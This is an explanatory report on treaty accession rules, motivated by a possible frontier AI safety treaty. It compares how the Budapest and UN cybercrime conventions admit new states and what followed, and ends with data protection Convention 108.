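# Treaty accession rules and the spread of frontier AI safety rules

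## How a state joins a treaty

Accession is the act by which a state joins a treaty without having signed it. It binds the state as fully as ratification binds a signatory. The negotiating states decide which other states may accede, from what date and on what conditions, and usually set this out in a few short articles at the end of the treaty. These terms may affect how far the treaty's rules spread, because a state can accede only if the text or the existing parties allow it. It is much harder to say how large this effect is compared with the other factors that influence whether states join.

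Few states host the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a small group of governments could in principle agree on rules for most of the leading developers. But someone could use a frontier model to produce a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen that harms a country with no AI industry and no part in the talks, and a developer that dislikes the rules could move to a state outside them. So far, national laws and summit declarations address frontier AI safety, but no binding treaty does. If a few states do conclude one, they will have to weigh a group small enough to agree on demanding rules against one wide enough to include the places where the harm may occur or the next developer may set up.

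### Signing, ratifying, acceding

The general law on joining treaties is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and had 119 parties in May 2026. Many of its articles are defaults that apply where a treaty has no rule of its own. Negotiators usually do include their own rules, in what lawyers call the final clauses.

The negotiating states normally adopt a treaty's text and then open it for signature. At a conference, adoption takes a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule. In a modern multilateral treaty, signature alone seldom binds a state. It signals that the government means to join later, and under Article 18 the state must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A signatory normally binds itself by ratifying the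 treaty. Some treaties call this step acceptance or approval, with the same legal effect. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state for which the treaty is in force is a party, and all other states are non-parties.

Accession collapses the two steps into one: the state deposits a single document and consents to the treaty. ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the training centre of the International Labour Organization, describes it as accepting "the offer or the opportunity" to join what other states have already negotiated and signed. Somebody has to make the offer, and Article 15 lists the ways of making it. A state can consent by accession when:

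- "the treaty provides that such consent may be expressed by that State" in this way;
- the negotiating states agreed on it in some other manner; or
- "all the parties have subsequently agreed" to it.

So where the negotiators made no provision for a state, a single unwilling party can keep that state out indefinitely.

No state has a general right to accede to treaties. The United Nations International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafted the convention, tried to create one. Its 1962 draft would have opened treaties on matters of general interest to "every State" unless the negotiators had provided otherwise. Some members wanted to override even texts that limited membership, while others thought the default itself went against existing practice. Governments were similarly divided. In 1965 the commission voted on several proposals and adopted none, and in 1966 it dropped the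 subject, which left negotiators free to decide who could join.

### Deposit, entry into force, reservations and withdrawal

The depositary is the state or organisation that keeps a treaty's original text, receives each government's documents and notifies the others. The UN Secretary-General was depositary for more than 500 treaties in 2003, according to the United Nations handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties*. Under Article 16, a state normally establishes its consent when it deposits its instrument, even if the other parties have not yet been notified. If a state sends its instrument of accession before the treaty allows, the Secretary-General holds it until the conditions for accession are met, and it does not count towards entry into force until then.

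Entry into force is the moment when a treaty starts to bind its parties. If the negotiators set no condition for it, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of all of them. That is so hard to achieve that, according to the United Nations handbook, the rule has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. Negotiators instead set an entry threshold, which can be just a number of states, such as two for a 1956 convention on slavery, forty for the 2003 tobacco convention and sixty for the statute of the International Criminal Court. A 1986 sister convention, on treaties made by international organisations, requires 35 states and had 34 in October 2026.

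A threshold can also require ratification by named states or by states responsible for a given share of the problem. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised states that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it. These conditions ensure that the states with the largest stake are in from the start, but according to the United Nations handbook they normally delay a treaty's entry into force.

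Accessions usually count alongside ratifications towards the threshold for a treaty's entry into force. Under an older doctrine, a state could not accede to a treaty before it entered into force. The United Nations commission rejected that doctrine in 1966, after finding that practically all modern treaties with accession clauses allowed early accession. It recalled that Hersch Lauterpacht, a former rapporteur, had warned that many treaties "might never enter into force but for accession".

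A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of some treaty provisions for itself. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may make one when it signs, ratifies or accedes, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The effect then differs from one pair of states to the next. If state A accedes with a reservation that B accepts and C objects to, the treaty applies between A and B with the provision modified for both states. Between A and C, the provision does not apply to the extent of the reservation, unless C definitely declares that it wants no treaty relations with A. The full text applies between B and C. Silence for twelve months normally counts as acceptance. However, Article 20 requires every party to accept the reservation if the treaty is among a limited number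 of states that each joined on the understanding that all would apply the whole text.

Under the United Nations commission's 1966 draft, if one state objected to another's reservation, the treaty would not have operated between the two unless the objector declared otherwise. The final text reversed this default, which made joining with reservations easier still. The commission had already defended its flexible approach as a way to widen membership. It argued that with a hundred or more states taking part, in very different economic and political conditions, the power to make reservations ought to help more of them join. The commission acknowledged that its evidence was thin. Many states had joined general treaties only with reservations, but nobody knew whether they would have stayed out or dropped their reservations if others had objected.

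A government considering accession also has to consider how it could leave. Parties leave by withdrawal, also called denunciation, on the terms the treaty sets. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires must wait for the war to end. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that this did not appear possible unless all the parties agreed.

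### Who may join, when, and on what terms

Accession clauses differ in which states they admit. An open treaty lets states outside the negotiating group join. Accession is free if they need nobody's consent, and many treaties on human rights, disarmament and the environment offer free accession to "all States". That wording caused trouble during the Cold War, because somebody had to decide whether East Germany, North Korea or North Vietnam was a state. Drafters avoided this problem with the "Vienna formula", which admits members of the United Nations or its specialised agencies, parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other state that the General Assembly invites. Some treaties had joint depositaries in rival capitals. According to the United Nations handbook, negotiators chose this arrangement because they wanted every state to join but could not acknowledge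 certain governments.

Other treaties offer accession by invitation, which requires existing parties to agree first. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime works this way for countries outside the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation that sponsored it and is separate from the European Union. A 2003 agreement on railways in the Arab Mashreq admits outsiders only if every party from the region approves. On paper, the World Trade Organization requires only a two-thirds majority of members to approve an applicant's terms. Some treaties are open only to the states that negotiated them. Others also admit organisations such as the European Union, usually with a provision that the organisation's ratification is not counted in addition to those of its member states.

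A state can usually join a treaty late. Most human rights treaties allow accession at any time, and other treaties usually allow it from the day after the period for signature closes. Disarmament treaties often allow accession only once they enter into force, but if they stay open for signature until then, every state can sign before that date or accede after it. Deadlines are less common, though the 1980 agreement on the Common Fund for Commodities gave signatories only until eighteen months after it entered into force to ratify. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a state that joins after an amendment has entered into force becomes party to the amended treaty, but the old version governs its dealings with any party that never accepted the change.

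Accession rules differ most in the terms of entry. Many treaties treat newcomers as equals, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and the rest, with different duties for each. A state joining Convention 108 on data protection is expected to have the necessary national law in place, and one joining the Chemical Weapons Convention becomes subject to international inspection. A 2000 protocol on child soldiers requires each state to declare the minimum age at which it will accept volunteers. Members of the Food Aid Convention each commit a stated quantity or value of food, while under the 1992 sugar agreement a governing council sets the conditions of entry. Under several Hague conventions on private law, accession takes effect only between the new party and those existing parties that accept it or do not object.

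### What it means for rules to spread

People who say that a treaty has spread may mean that it has many parties, that the states which matter most for its subject have joined, or that states outside it follow its rules anyway. A treaty can achieve one of these without the others. The number of parties is the easiest to measure but often the least informative, which is why the Kyoto negotiators made entry into force depend on which states joined as well as on reaching 55 parties. If a treaty cannot enter into force without certain listed states, it could gain every other country as a party and still not be binding on any of them.

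Adoption of a treaty's rules by non-parties is the hardest outcome to see in treaty records. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. A non-party can accept an obligation in writing, and a treaty rule can come to bind it as customary law. More simply, its parliament can copy the rule into a national statute. No accession clause prevents this, so a restrictive clause may keep some states out of a treaty without much reducing the influence of its rules.

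These outcomes are difficult to attribute to a clause, because treaties also differ in subject, in what members gain and in which powerful states sponsor them, and the choice of clause tends to vary with those differences. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, gives the theoretical reason: states deliberately choose membership rules to suit the problem they face, as they do the range of issues covered, centralisation, control over the institution and flexibility. On that view, a treaty may have both an open clause and many parties because its subject appealed to many states from the start.

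The Law of the Sea Convention shows that an accession clause alone can explain little about which states join a treaty. The 1982 text was open to all states, but industrialised states objected to its provisions on seabed mining. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began consultations that led to a 1994 agreement, which reworked the mining rules and left the accession clause unchanged. According to the UN handbook, most industrialised states would not have become parties without changes to the mining rules.

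Accession clauses can still matter. Koremenos and colleagues also stress that institutions are slow to adapt: Germany and Japan could not reverse the 1944–45 decision that excluded them from the Security Council, long after their influence had changed. An accession clause can likewise stay in force after circumstances change, so a state that applies thirty years later faces a rule written without it in mind. If clauses have an effect of their own, it should be easiest to see in late applications like these, and in pairs of treaties that cover the same subject but admit members on different terms.

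## Cybercrime: the Budapest Convention and the UN convention

Two treaties on cybercrime have nearly opposite rules for new members. The Council of Europe opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001, and a state that had no part in drafting it can join only if every existing party agrees. The UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and any state can join it without anyone's approval. The texts overlap heavily because the UN negotiators took the core of theirs from the Budapest Convention, so comparing the two is useful for studying what an accession clause does. The comparison is far from controlled, however, because the treaties are 23 years apart, they have different sponsors and thresholds for entry into force, and only the Budapest Convention has entered into force.

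Each treaty obliges its parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into computer systems, to give investigators powers to secure electronic evidence, and to help each other with investigations. Each party therefore has a reason to care who else joins, since it may be willing to pass evidence to some foreign police forces but very reluctant to pass it to others.

### How a state joins the Budapest Convention

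Article 37 of the Budapest Convention governs accession by states that did not help to draft it. In practice, the first step is to have a law, or at least a draft, indicating that the state already applies the convention's provisions or is likely to, according to *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a Council of Europe leaflet for interested governments. The foreign minister or another authorised representative then writes to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to express interest in acceding. In principle, the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, could invite a state that has not asked, but the custom is for the state to write first, according to the Council's general note on its treaties, *Participation of Non-member States*.

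The secretariat next consults the member states' delegations and the parties from outside the organisation. All 82 parties have to agree, and each accession adds another possible veto. The secretariat does this before it formally puts the request on the Committee of Ministers' agenda, so a state that meets resistance may never receive an official refusal. The Council's published lists of invited states do not show requests that stalled, so outsiders cannot tell how often the need for unanimity has kept a state out.

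If the consultation goes well, a rapporteur group of the Committee of Ministers examines the request and the Committee decides on it, usually through the ministers' deputies. The Committee can also ask experts whether the state's law is compatible with Council of Europe standards, as happens more routinely with candidates for Convention 108 on data protection. Such a review considerably prolongs the procedure, which can then easily take more than a year.

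The Committee then issues an invitation, which under a decision of April 2013 is valid for five years. In that time the state has to finish its legislation and obtain whatever approval its constitution requires. To accede, it deposits its instrument of accession with the Council of Europe. By custom a representative brings the document to Strasbourg and signs a record of the deposit together with the Secretary General or a deputy, but a state that finds it hard to send someone can use a diplomatic courier. The state must make any reservations when it deposits the instrument, because the Council does not accept them later. The convention takes effect for the new party on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the deposit.

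Papua New Guinea became a party almost two years after it was invited. Its invitation was valid until October 2029, so it must have been issued in October 2024. The country deposited its instrument of accession on 6 May 2026, and the convention took effect for it on 1 September 2026. Kenya and Malawi, whose invitations have the same expiry date, had not yet acceded in June 2026. The Council of Europe uses much the same procedure for its convention on artificial intelligence.

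The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa did not have to go through these steps. They were not members of the Council of Europe, but they took part in the negotiations, and the convention lets non-members that did so sign and ratify on the same terms as members. A later vote on admitting them would have served little purpose, because the other negotiators had already accepted them as partners and settled the obligations with them. The Council also had a practical reason to make joining easy for the United States in particular, since American companies hold much of the electronic evidence that police elsewhere want.

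An invitation to accede has some value even before a state joins. Invited states and signatories sit as observers in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties assess how the treaty is working, agree guidance on its meaning and prepare new legal instruments. A state that has asked to accede may also become a priority for help from the Council's cybercrime office in Romania, which helps governments draft laws and trains the officials who apply them. According to the Council's leaflet, companies seem more willing to cooperate with the authorities of parties, and more than twenty years of experience indicate "no disadvantages" in joining. The leaflet promotes the Council's own treaty, but the assistance exists, and costs are an obstacle for some governments. The cybercrime office has found that some governments hold back from passing cybercrime laws because they lack the capacity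 to apply them.

### Who has joined

On 2 June 2026 the Budapest Convention had 82 parties, two signatories that had not ratified it (Ireland and South Africa) and 13 states invited to accede, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seven months earlier it had 81 parties, two signatories and 14 invited states. Papua New Guinea's accession accounts for the difference.

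The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) records that Burkina Faso's invitation to accede lapsed in December 2024 and Niger's in April 2025. Both countries had military coups while their invitations were open, which may explain why they did not accede, but the Council gives no reasons. Trinidad and Tobago's invitation ran until October 2026. Mexico's has no expiry date on the list, perhaps because it is older than the five-year limit. The limit gives an invited government a deadline. It also ends the parties' commitment to admit a state whose government or laws may have changed completely since they agreed to invite it.

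The Budapest Convention also allows a rough comparison between states that could join without an invitation and states that needed one. About 51 states could join without an invitation: the 46 present members of the Council of Europe, Russia until it left the organisation in 2022, and the four non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty. Of these, 48 are parties, compared with 34 of the other 142 members of the United Nations, or about one in four. The invitation requirement explains at most part of this gap, because the states that needed no invitation had mostly helped to write the treaty or belonged to an organisation that expected its members to join. Ireland, South Africa and Russia did not become parties even though they could have joined without an invitation. South Africa signed in 2001 but has not ratified in the 25 years since.

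The accession rule in Article 37 has stayed the same, so something else must explain why accession has recently accelerated. The convention had 57 parties, signatories and invited states in January 2013, 71 in January 2018, 74 in February 2020 and 97 at the end of 2025. Fourteen states acceded between December 2023 and May 2026, most of them in Africa and the Pacific. Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the convention's committee, wrote in Just Security, an online law journal, in October 2025 that interest had surged since 2022 because of a new protocol on electronic evidence and the attention that the UN negotiations had brought to the older treaty.

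The Council has added two protocols, and parties to the convention can join either without a new request or another vote. The First Protocol, of 2003, requires states to criminalise racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems. It had 38 parties in June 2026, fewer than half as many as the convention, and the United States has not signed it. Because the protocol is a separate treaty, states that objected to it on free speech grounds could still join the convention. The Second Protocol, opened in May 2022, lets investigators request subscriber information directly from service providers in other countries and speeds up cooperation in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by June 2026 it had four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. Another 48 states had signed but not ratified it, and 30 parties to the convention had not signed. A state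 that joins the convention can use this faster cooperation once it and others have ratified the protocol, which gives outsiders a reason to accept the admission procedure.

### Laws that match the treaty without membership

Many countries have drawn on the Budapest Convention in their own law without joining it. By the end of 2025, 97 of the 193 members of the United Nations (50 per cent) were parties, signatories or invited states, according to *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), a survey that the Council of Europe's cybercrime office updates regularly. The office found that 164 members (85 per cent) had used the convention as a guideline or at least as a source for some provisions of their law.

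| Region (states) | Party, signatory or invited, 2013 and 2025 | Convention used as a model, 2013 and 2025 | Criminal law largely matching, 2013 and 2025 | Investigative powers largely matching, 2013 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 3, 18 | 21, 44 | 6, 34 | 5, 27 |
| Americas (35) | 8, 18 | 22, 28 | 10, 24 | 5, 19 |
| Asia (42) | 2, 8 | 25, 31 | 13, 21 | 8, 12 |
| Europe (48) | 43, 46 | 46, 47 | 38, 46 | 31, 37 |
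| Oceania (14) | 1, 7 | 10, 14 | 3, 9 | 1, 9 |
| All (193) | 57, 97 | 124, 164 | 70, 134 | 50, 104 |

The gap is widest in Asia, where only 19 per cent of states have a formal tie to the treaty but 74 per cent have used it as a model. The 19 per cent represents eight states, of which four are parties (Israel, Japan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka) and four had only been invited to join. India has borrowed from the convention without joining it. Its Information Technology Act, which parliament amended in 2008, covers many of the same offences. *Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*, a 2016 overview on Legally India by a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi, described the convention as being followed even by states that had not signed it.

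The office also found that the number of states whose criminal law largely matches the convention's offences rose from 70 in January 2013 to 134 in December 2025. Fewer states have matching investigative powers, such as the power to order a provider to preserve data, but their number rose from 50 to 104 over the same period. The number with such powers rose from 5 to 27 in Africa but only from 8 to 12 in Asia. Africa also added far more members to the convention, so the figures could mean that offences spread easily by imitation while the harder procedural reforms follow membership.

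The evidence alone cannot support that reading. One problem is that a state is expected to have a law or a draft before the parties invite it, so some of the link between membership and matching laws exists because reform comes first. Assistance is another complication. By 2025, 186 states had taken part in the Council's cybercrime activities, and the office names this work as one reason for the treaty's influence beyond its members. A state may have changed its law because of training, because a neighbour had done so, or because it was preparing to apply.

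The counts themselves are also uncertain. The survey comes from the treaty's own secretariat, which has an interest in showing wide influence, although it says the findings do not necessarily reflect the Council's official position. The office calls the survey a "cursory overview". Using the convention as a model may mean no more than that a law follows its structure or borrows some of its concepts, and a state can count as largely matching the convention without being fully in line with it. An independent lawyer who read all 193 bodies of law might arrive at quite different totals. The direction of change is more reliable than the levels. In 2013, more than twice as many states had borrowed from the convention as had any formal tie to it.

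### Why Russia and India stayed out and Brazil joined

Russia could have signed the Budapest Convention without an invitation for two decades, because it belonged to the Council of Europe from 1996 to March 2022 and took part in preparing the convention between 1997 and 2001. It was the only Council of Europe member that never signed, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

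From 2004 the Russian foreign ministry campaigned against the Budapest Convention, mainly because of Article 32. Article 32(b) allows police in one party to obtain data stored in another without asking that state's authorities, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees voluntarily. Russia argued that this violated its sovereignty because foreign police could obtain data on its territory through a private person or company. Seger replied in Just Security that G8 justice and interior ministers had agreed to the provision at a meeting in Moscow in October 1999. He believed Russia stayed out because most parties rejected its idea of state control over information and because it had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime.

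Seger worked for the treaty for years and is not a neutral judge of Russian motives, but the dates support part of the argument. President Putin signed a doctrine on information security in September 2000, during the Budapest negotiations. In June 2001, five months before the convention opened for signature, Russia and eleven other former Soviet states concluded their own agreement on computer offences. Five of the twelve, including Ukraine and Azerbaijan, later also joined the Budapest Convention.

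India's objections have more to do with how the treaty was made. Its officials have been reluctant to join a treaty that India had no part in drafting, and they shared Russia's concern about Article 32(b). In 2018 the home ministry favoured joining because cybercrime was rising, while the Intelligence Bureau, the domestic security service, objected that sharing data with foreign police would infringe Indian sovereignty. India is not on the Council of Europe's lists of parties, signatories and invited states, and it seems never to have requested an invitation. If so, the other parties never had to decide whether to let India in.

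Brazil was also absent from the drafting, and for years it preferred the idea of a UN treaty. But it received an invitation to join in December 2019, deposited its instrument of accession in November 2022 and became a party in March 2023. In 2019 the foreign ministry argued that membership would give Brazilian authorities faster access to electronic evidence under foreign jurisdiction. Prosecutors and police routinely need such evidence because the large platforms that Brazilians use are mostly American.

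Brazil joined and India did not, although both had the same complaint about the same clause, so the clause cannot explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that Brazilian officials who wanted evidence from abroad won the argument at home, while in India the security service's concerns carried more weight. This interpretation rests on two cases, and other differences may have mattered, such as Brazil's closer alignment with Western governments in 2019.

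No accession clause could have resolved the complaint about drafting. Even free accession in 2001 would only have let India join a finished text, which is all that accession by invitation offered. A new party can, however, help to interpret the convention and negotiate future instruments, which the Council's leaflet presents as a benefit of joining for states that missed the original negotiations. If India had joined before talks on the Second Protocol began in 2017, it could have taken part in them as a party.

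### From a Russian resolution to Hanoi

Russia wanted a different treaty and lobbied for a global cybercrime convention at a UN crime congress in Salvador, Brazil, in April 2010. It failed, but governments agreed as a compromise to set up an expert group, which met seven times between 2011 and 2021 without agreeing that a treaty was needed. Russia presented its own draft at a conference of security services in St Petersburg in July 2016 and had another draft circulated at the United Nations in October 2017.

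Western governments had long resisted a UN cybercrime treaty. The abstract of Seger's 2025 journal article, *The 'Hanoi Convention' against cybercrime*, attributes more than thirty years without one mainly to most democratic countries' fears of major risks to human rights, the rule of law and a free internet. In December 2019 Russia got round that resistance with a General Assembly resolution, which needs only a majority of the votes cast. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, counted seventeen co-sponsors alongside Russia, among them China, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* describes the resolution as having only minority support. The vote was 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, so the states in favour were a majority of those that took a side but well under half of the UN's members.

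The resolution created an Ad Hoc Committee open to all member states, which began negotiating in New York in early 2022, a few days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. States that had not taken part in the Budapest negotiations could now participate, and some held offices on the committee. Indonesia provided the rapporteur, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Russia, China, Iran and India pressed for many additional offences, including speech that promotes extremism or threatens national security.

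The states that wanted a broader treaty got very little of what they sought. A coalition made up mostly of states aligned with the Budapest Convention held out for a narrow criminal justice treaty with safeguards, and the UN committee adopted the text by consensus in August 2024. On the final day, Iran tried, with Russian support, to have the human rights safeguards removed, but failed. According to Seger, the provisions on offences, investigative powers and cooperation are copied from the Budapest Convention, but the newer tools of its Second Protocol are missing. Human rights organisations and technology companies still opposed the treaty. They argued that it gives governments broad surveillance powers, extends cooperation to crimes that do not involve hacking, and has safeguards too weak to stop repressive governments from using it against dissidents.

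The UN convention is easy to join. Under Article 64, it is open for signature to all states, and to regional organisations such as the European Union, until 31 December 2026. A state that misses the date can accede later without anyone's consent. It needs no draft law or letter of interest, and there is no expert review or vote. North Korea and Palestine have signed.

However, the UN convention needs forty ratifications or accessions and takes effect ninety days after the fortieth. The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and entered into force in July 2004.

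### Signatures and ratifications so far

In Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, 71 states and the European Union signed the UN convention, with Vietnam, Russia and China among the first. Observers had expected about thirty signatures, and the United Nations called the turnout one of the most significant at such a ceremony in a decade. The convention had 79 signatories by July 2026, and thirteen more signed during the week of the General Assembly in September. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* has the latest list, with 96 signatories (95 states and the European Union).

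Ratification of the UN convention has been slow. Qatar ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam followed in April. There were still only three ratifications in early December 2026 (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*), and the treaty needs 37 more to enter into force. Russia, which started the process, planned to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of the year and to attach reservations. A slow start is normal for this kind of treaty, since governments must first change their criminal law. The Budapest Convention had two ratifications, from Albania and Croatia, at the end of 2002, a little over a year after it opened for signature, but it needed only three more to enter into force.

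So the UN convention's 96 signatories and the Budapest Convention's 82 parties don't yet show that free accession is the more successful rule. A government can sign for reasons that have little to do with ratifying soon. According to the Just Security analysis of the signing, many states see joining as a way to modify the treaty later and influence how governments apply it. Britain and Australia made a version of this argument when they signed, saying they could influence implementation from inside.

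The list of signatories shows more about whom the UN treaty reaches. A comparison with the Budapest lists gives the following picture for the 95 states that have signed:

- 44 are already parties to the Budapest Convention, including Brazil, France, Germany, Nigeria and the United Kingdom;
- two, Ireland and South Africa, have signed the Budapest Convention without ratifying it;
- five, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Mozambique, Timor-Leste and Uruguay, were on the list of invited states in June 2026; and
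- 44 have no current tie to it, including China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

An open treaty could bring in the 44 states in the last group. If they ratify, they will take on offences and investigative powers that come largely from the Budapest Convention, without any European government having agreed to admit them. Burkina Faso, one of the 44, let its Budapest invitation lapse in December 2024 and signed the UN convention in Hanoi ten months later. This is only one signature, but it is what one would expect from a state that found the UN's terms easier or preferred the UN as a sponsor.

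Parties to the Budapest Convention were slower to sign than other states. They made up 29 of the 71 states that signed in Hanoi and 14 of the 24 that have signed since. Those 14 include Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. Another 38 Budapest parties have not signed, including the United States, Japan, Israel, New Zealand and Ukraine, which stayed away from the negotiations for political reasons. These 38 lose little by waiting, because they can still accede after the signing deadline.

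India has complained that it had no hand in the Budapest text, and its slowness to sign the UN convention, which it did help negotiate, tests that complaint. *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that India spent five years negotiating the convention but had not signed it when the BRICS group of emerging economies endorsed it in Delhi in September 2026. India signed on 25 September, eleven months after the treaty opened for signature in Hanoi. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the agreement would strengthen international cooperation for a safer digital future, according to Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026). Indonesia, which has no tie to the Budapest Convention, signed a day earlier. In *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, Agusman and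 Rosandry (2026) promptly urged their government to ratify, partly because Indonesia had helped to write the text.

These two signatures are only weak evidence that states prefer treaties they helped negotiate. India's delay suggests that taking part in the negotiations did not settle its doubts, and neither country has yet accepted any obligation.

The three ratifications are also an early sign that free entry may make parties' obligations less uniform. All three states have excluded Article 63(2), which allows disputes between parties to go to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan and Qatar have made further reservations. Qatar says it is not bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, because they conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and its social values. The Budapest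 Convention allows only the reservations on a fixed list, whereas the UN convention has no such list and subjects most reservations only to the general test of compatibility with a treaty's object and purpose. The Dutch database shows no objections so far to the three states' reservations.

Vietnam also declared that it would treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same. Parties to an open treaty cannot choose which states join, so they have to be selective about individual requests instead. The UN convention lets a party refuse assistance if a request discriminates on grounds such as religion, ethnic origin or political opinion. The Budapest Convention also lets parties refuse politically motivated requests, but its members can keep a state out if they expect to refuse most of its requests.

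### Did the invitation rule provoke the rival treaty?

Apart from Article 32, Russia's main public argument against the Budapest Convention was that it was "too European" ever to become universal. Russia was the leading sponsor of the UN treaty, yet it could have signed the Budapest Convention at any time until 2022. This is evidence against the idea that accession by invitation produced the UN treaty, since one would then expect its backers to be states that had wanted to join the convention and could not. Russia's policy on information security was older than the convention, and the offences it wanted the UN to adopt had nothing to do with who may accede. It is hard to see what change to Article 37 would have satisfied Russia.

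China, Iran and North Korea, by contrast, would have needed the consent of every party, including the United States, to join. That requirement might well have kept them out, but there is no sign that any of them applied, and they also supported Russia's positions on content.

The rule is more likely to have mattered to the many developing countries whose votes carried the 2019 resolution. Two months after the vote, only ten of Africa's 54 states and four of Asia's 42 had any formal tie to the Budapest Convention, while European states made up 46 of the 74 that did. Calling the convention a European club was unfair, since any state could ask to join, but the description was easy to believe. A government had to ask the Council of Europe for permission, and dozens of foreign governments could refuse.

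Still, the accounts of why these countries voted as they did emphasise other motives. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* reports that some saw the new process as a response to the lack of cybercrime legislation in their regions. A Lawfare article on Russian and Chinese initiatives at the UN points to the costs of cybercrime, which poorer countries are ill equipped to absorb, and to resentment that the internet economy's gains are shared so unequally. Neither gives the Budapest accession procedure as a reason. Nobody seems to have asked these governments whether open accession would have changed their vote.

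Offering free accession would probably also have required the Budapest negotiators to change other parts of the treaty. Democratic governments had spent decades resisting a UN cybercrime treaty because they feared how other governments would use it. Control over admission probably made it easier for them to accept shared investigative powers in 2001, when they could not know who would apply later. Without that control, they might have agreed to less, or some might have stayed out.

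The evidence suggests that the invitation rule did not cause the rival treaty, though it gave Russia an argument that appealed to states with grievances of their own. The absence of most developing countries from the drafting gave Russia another. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both made the Budapest Convention look like a treaty that belonged to other countries. Russia's success did not weaken the Budapest Convention. If Seger is right about the surge since 2022, more than a decade of campaigning for a replacement, and the negotiations that followed, brought the convention more members than it might otherwise have gained.

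Governments still disagree about which crimes the UN convention should cover. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also agreed, as a compromise with Russia, to start negotiating a protocol with additional offences, which governments will meet to consider in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals that Russia and China have already submitted. China wants to criminalise gambling, intellectual property offences and the intentional spread of false information using AI. Russia's list is longer and includes extremism, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before adding any crime.

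States have also failed to agree on how far civil society groups may take part in the conference that will oversee the UN convention. That dispute matters more under an open treaty. The Budapest parties can decide which states join them in revising their rules or writing new ones, whereas every state that ratifies the UN convention can take part, including those that wanted a different treaty from the start.

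## Data protection: Convention 108 and its 2018 revision

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's treaty on personal data, opened for signature in January 1981, twenty years before the Council's treaty on cybercrime. It was the first binding treaty on data protection. It restricts the processing of sensitive information, such as records of a person's health, politics or religion, and gives people the right to learn what others store about them and to have mistakes corrected. As with the cybercrime treaty, states outside the Council join by invitation. But a candidate for Convention 108 needs a data protection law that meets the treaty's standard, and a committee of the parties gives an opinion on that law before the ministers decide.

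The parties have a practical reason to check a state's data protection before admitting it. A party may not normally block the transfer of personal data to another party on privacy grounds alone, so if they admit a state with weak protection, their own citizens' data can flow there.

### The 2008 decision to admit outsiders

Article 23 lets the Committee of Ministers invite "any State not a member of the Council of Europe" to accede. The decision requires two-thirds of the votes cast, a majority of all members, and a unanimous vote of the members that are parties to the convention. The secretariat also consults parties that are not Council members, according to *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (2022), a note by the Council's treaty office, but these parties have no vote. Uruguay can therefore comment on a candidate but not block it. Russia,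 a party since 2013, lost its vote on new accessions when it left the Council in 2022.

The ministers have had this power since October 1985, when the convention entered into force for France, Germany, Norway, Spain and Sweden. They invited nobody for more than two decades. In 2008 the convention's consultative committee, on which every party has a representative, recommended admitting non-member states whose data protection laws met the convention's requirements. On 2 July 2008 the Committee of Ministers agreed to examine any request in light of this recommendation and told the secretariat to publicise the treaty, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *PL&B International E-news, Issue 71* (2008). It also agreed that the secretariat would consult the consultative committee on every request.

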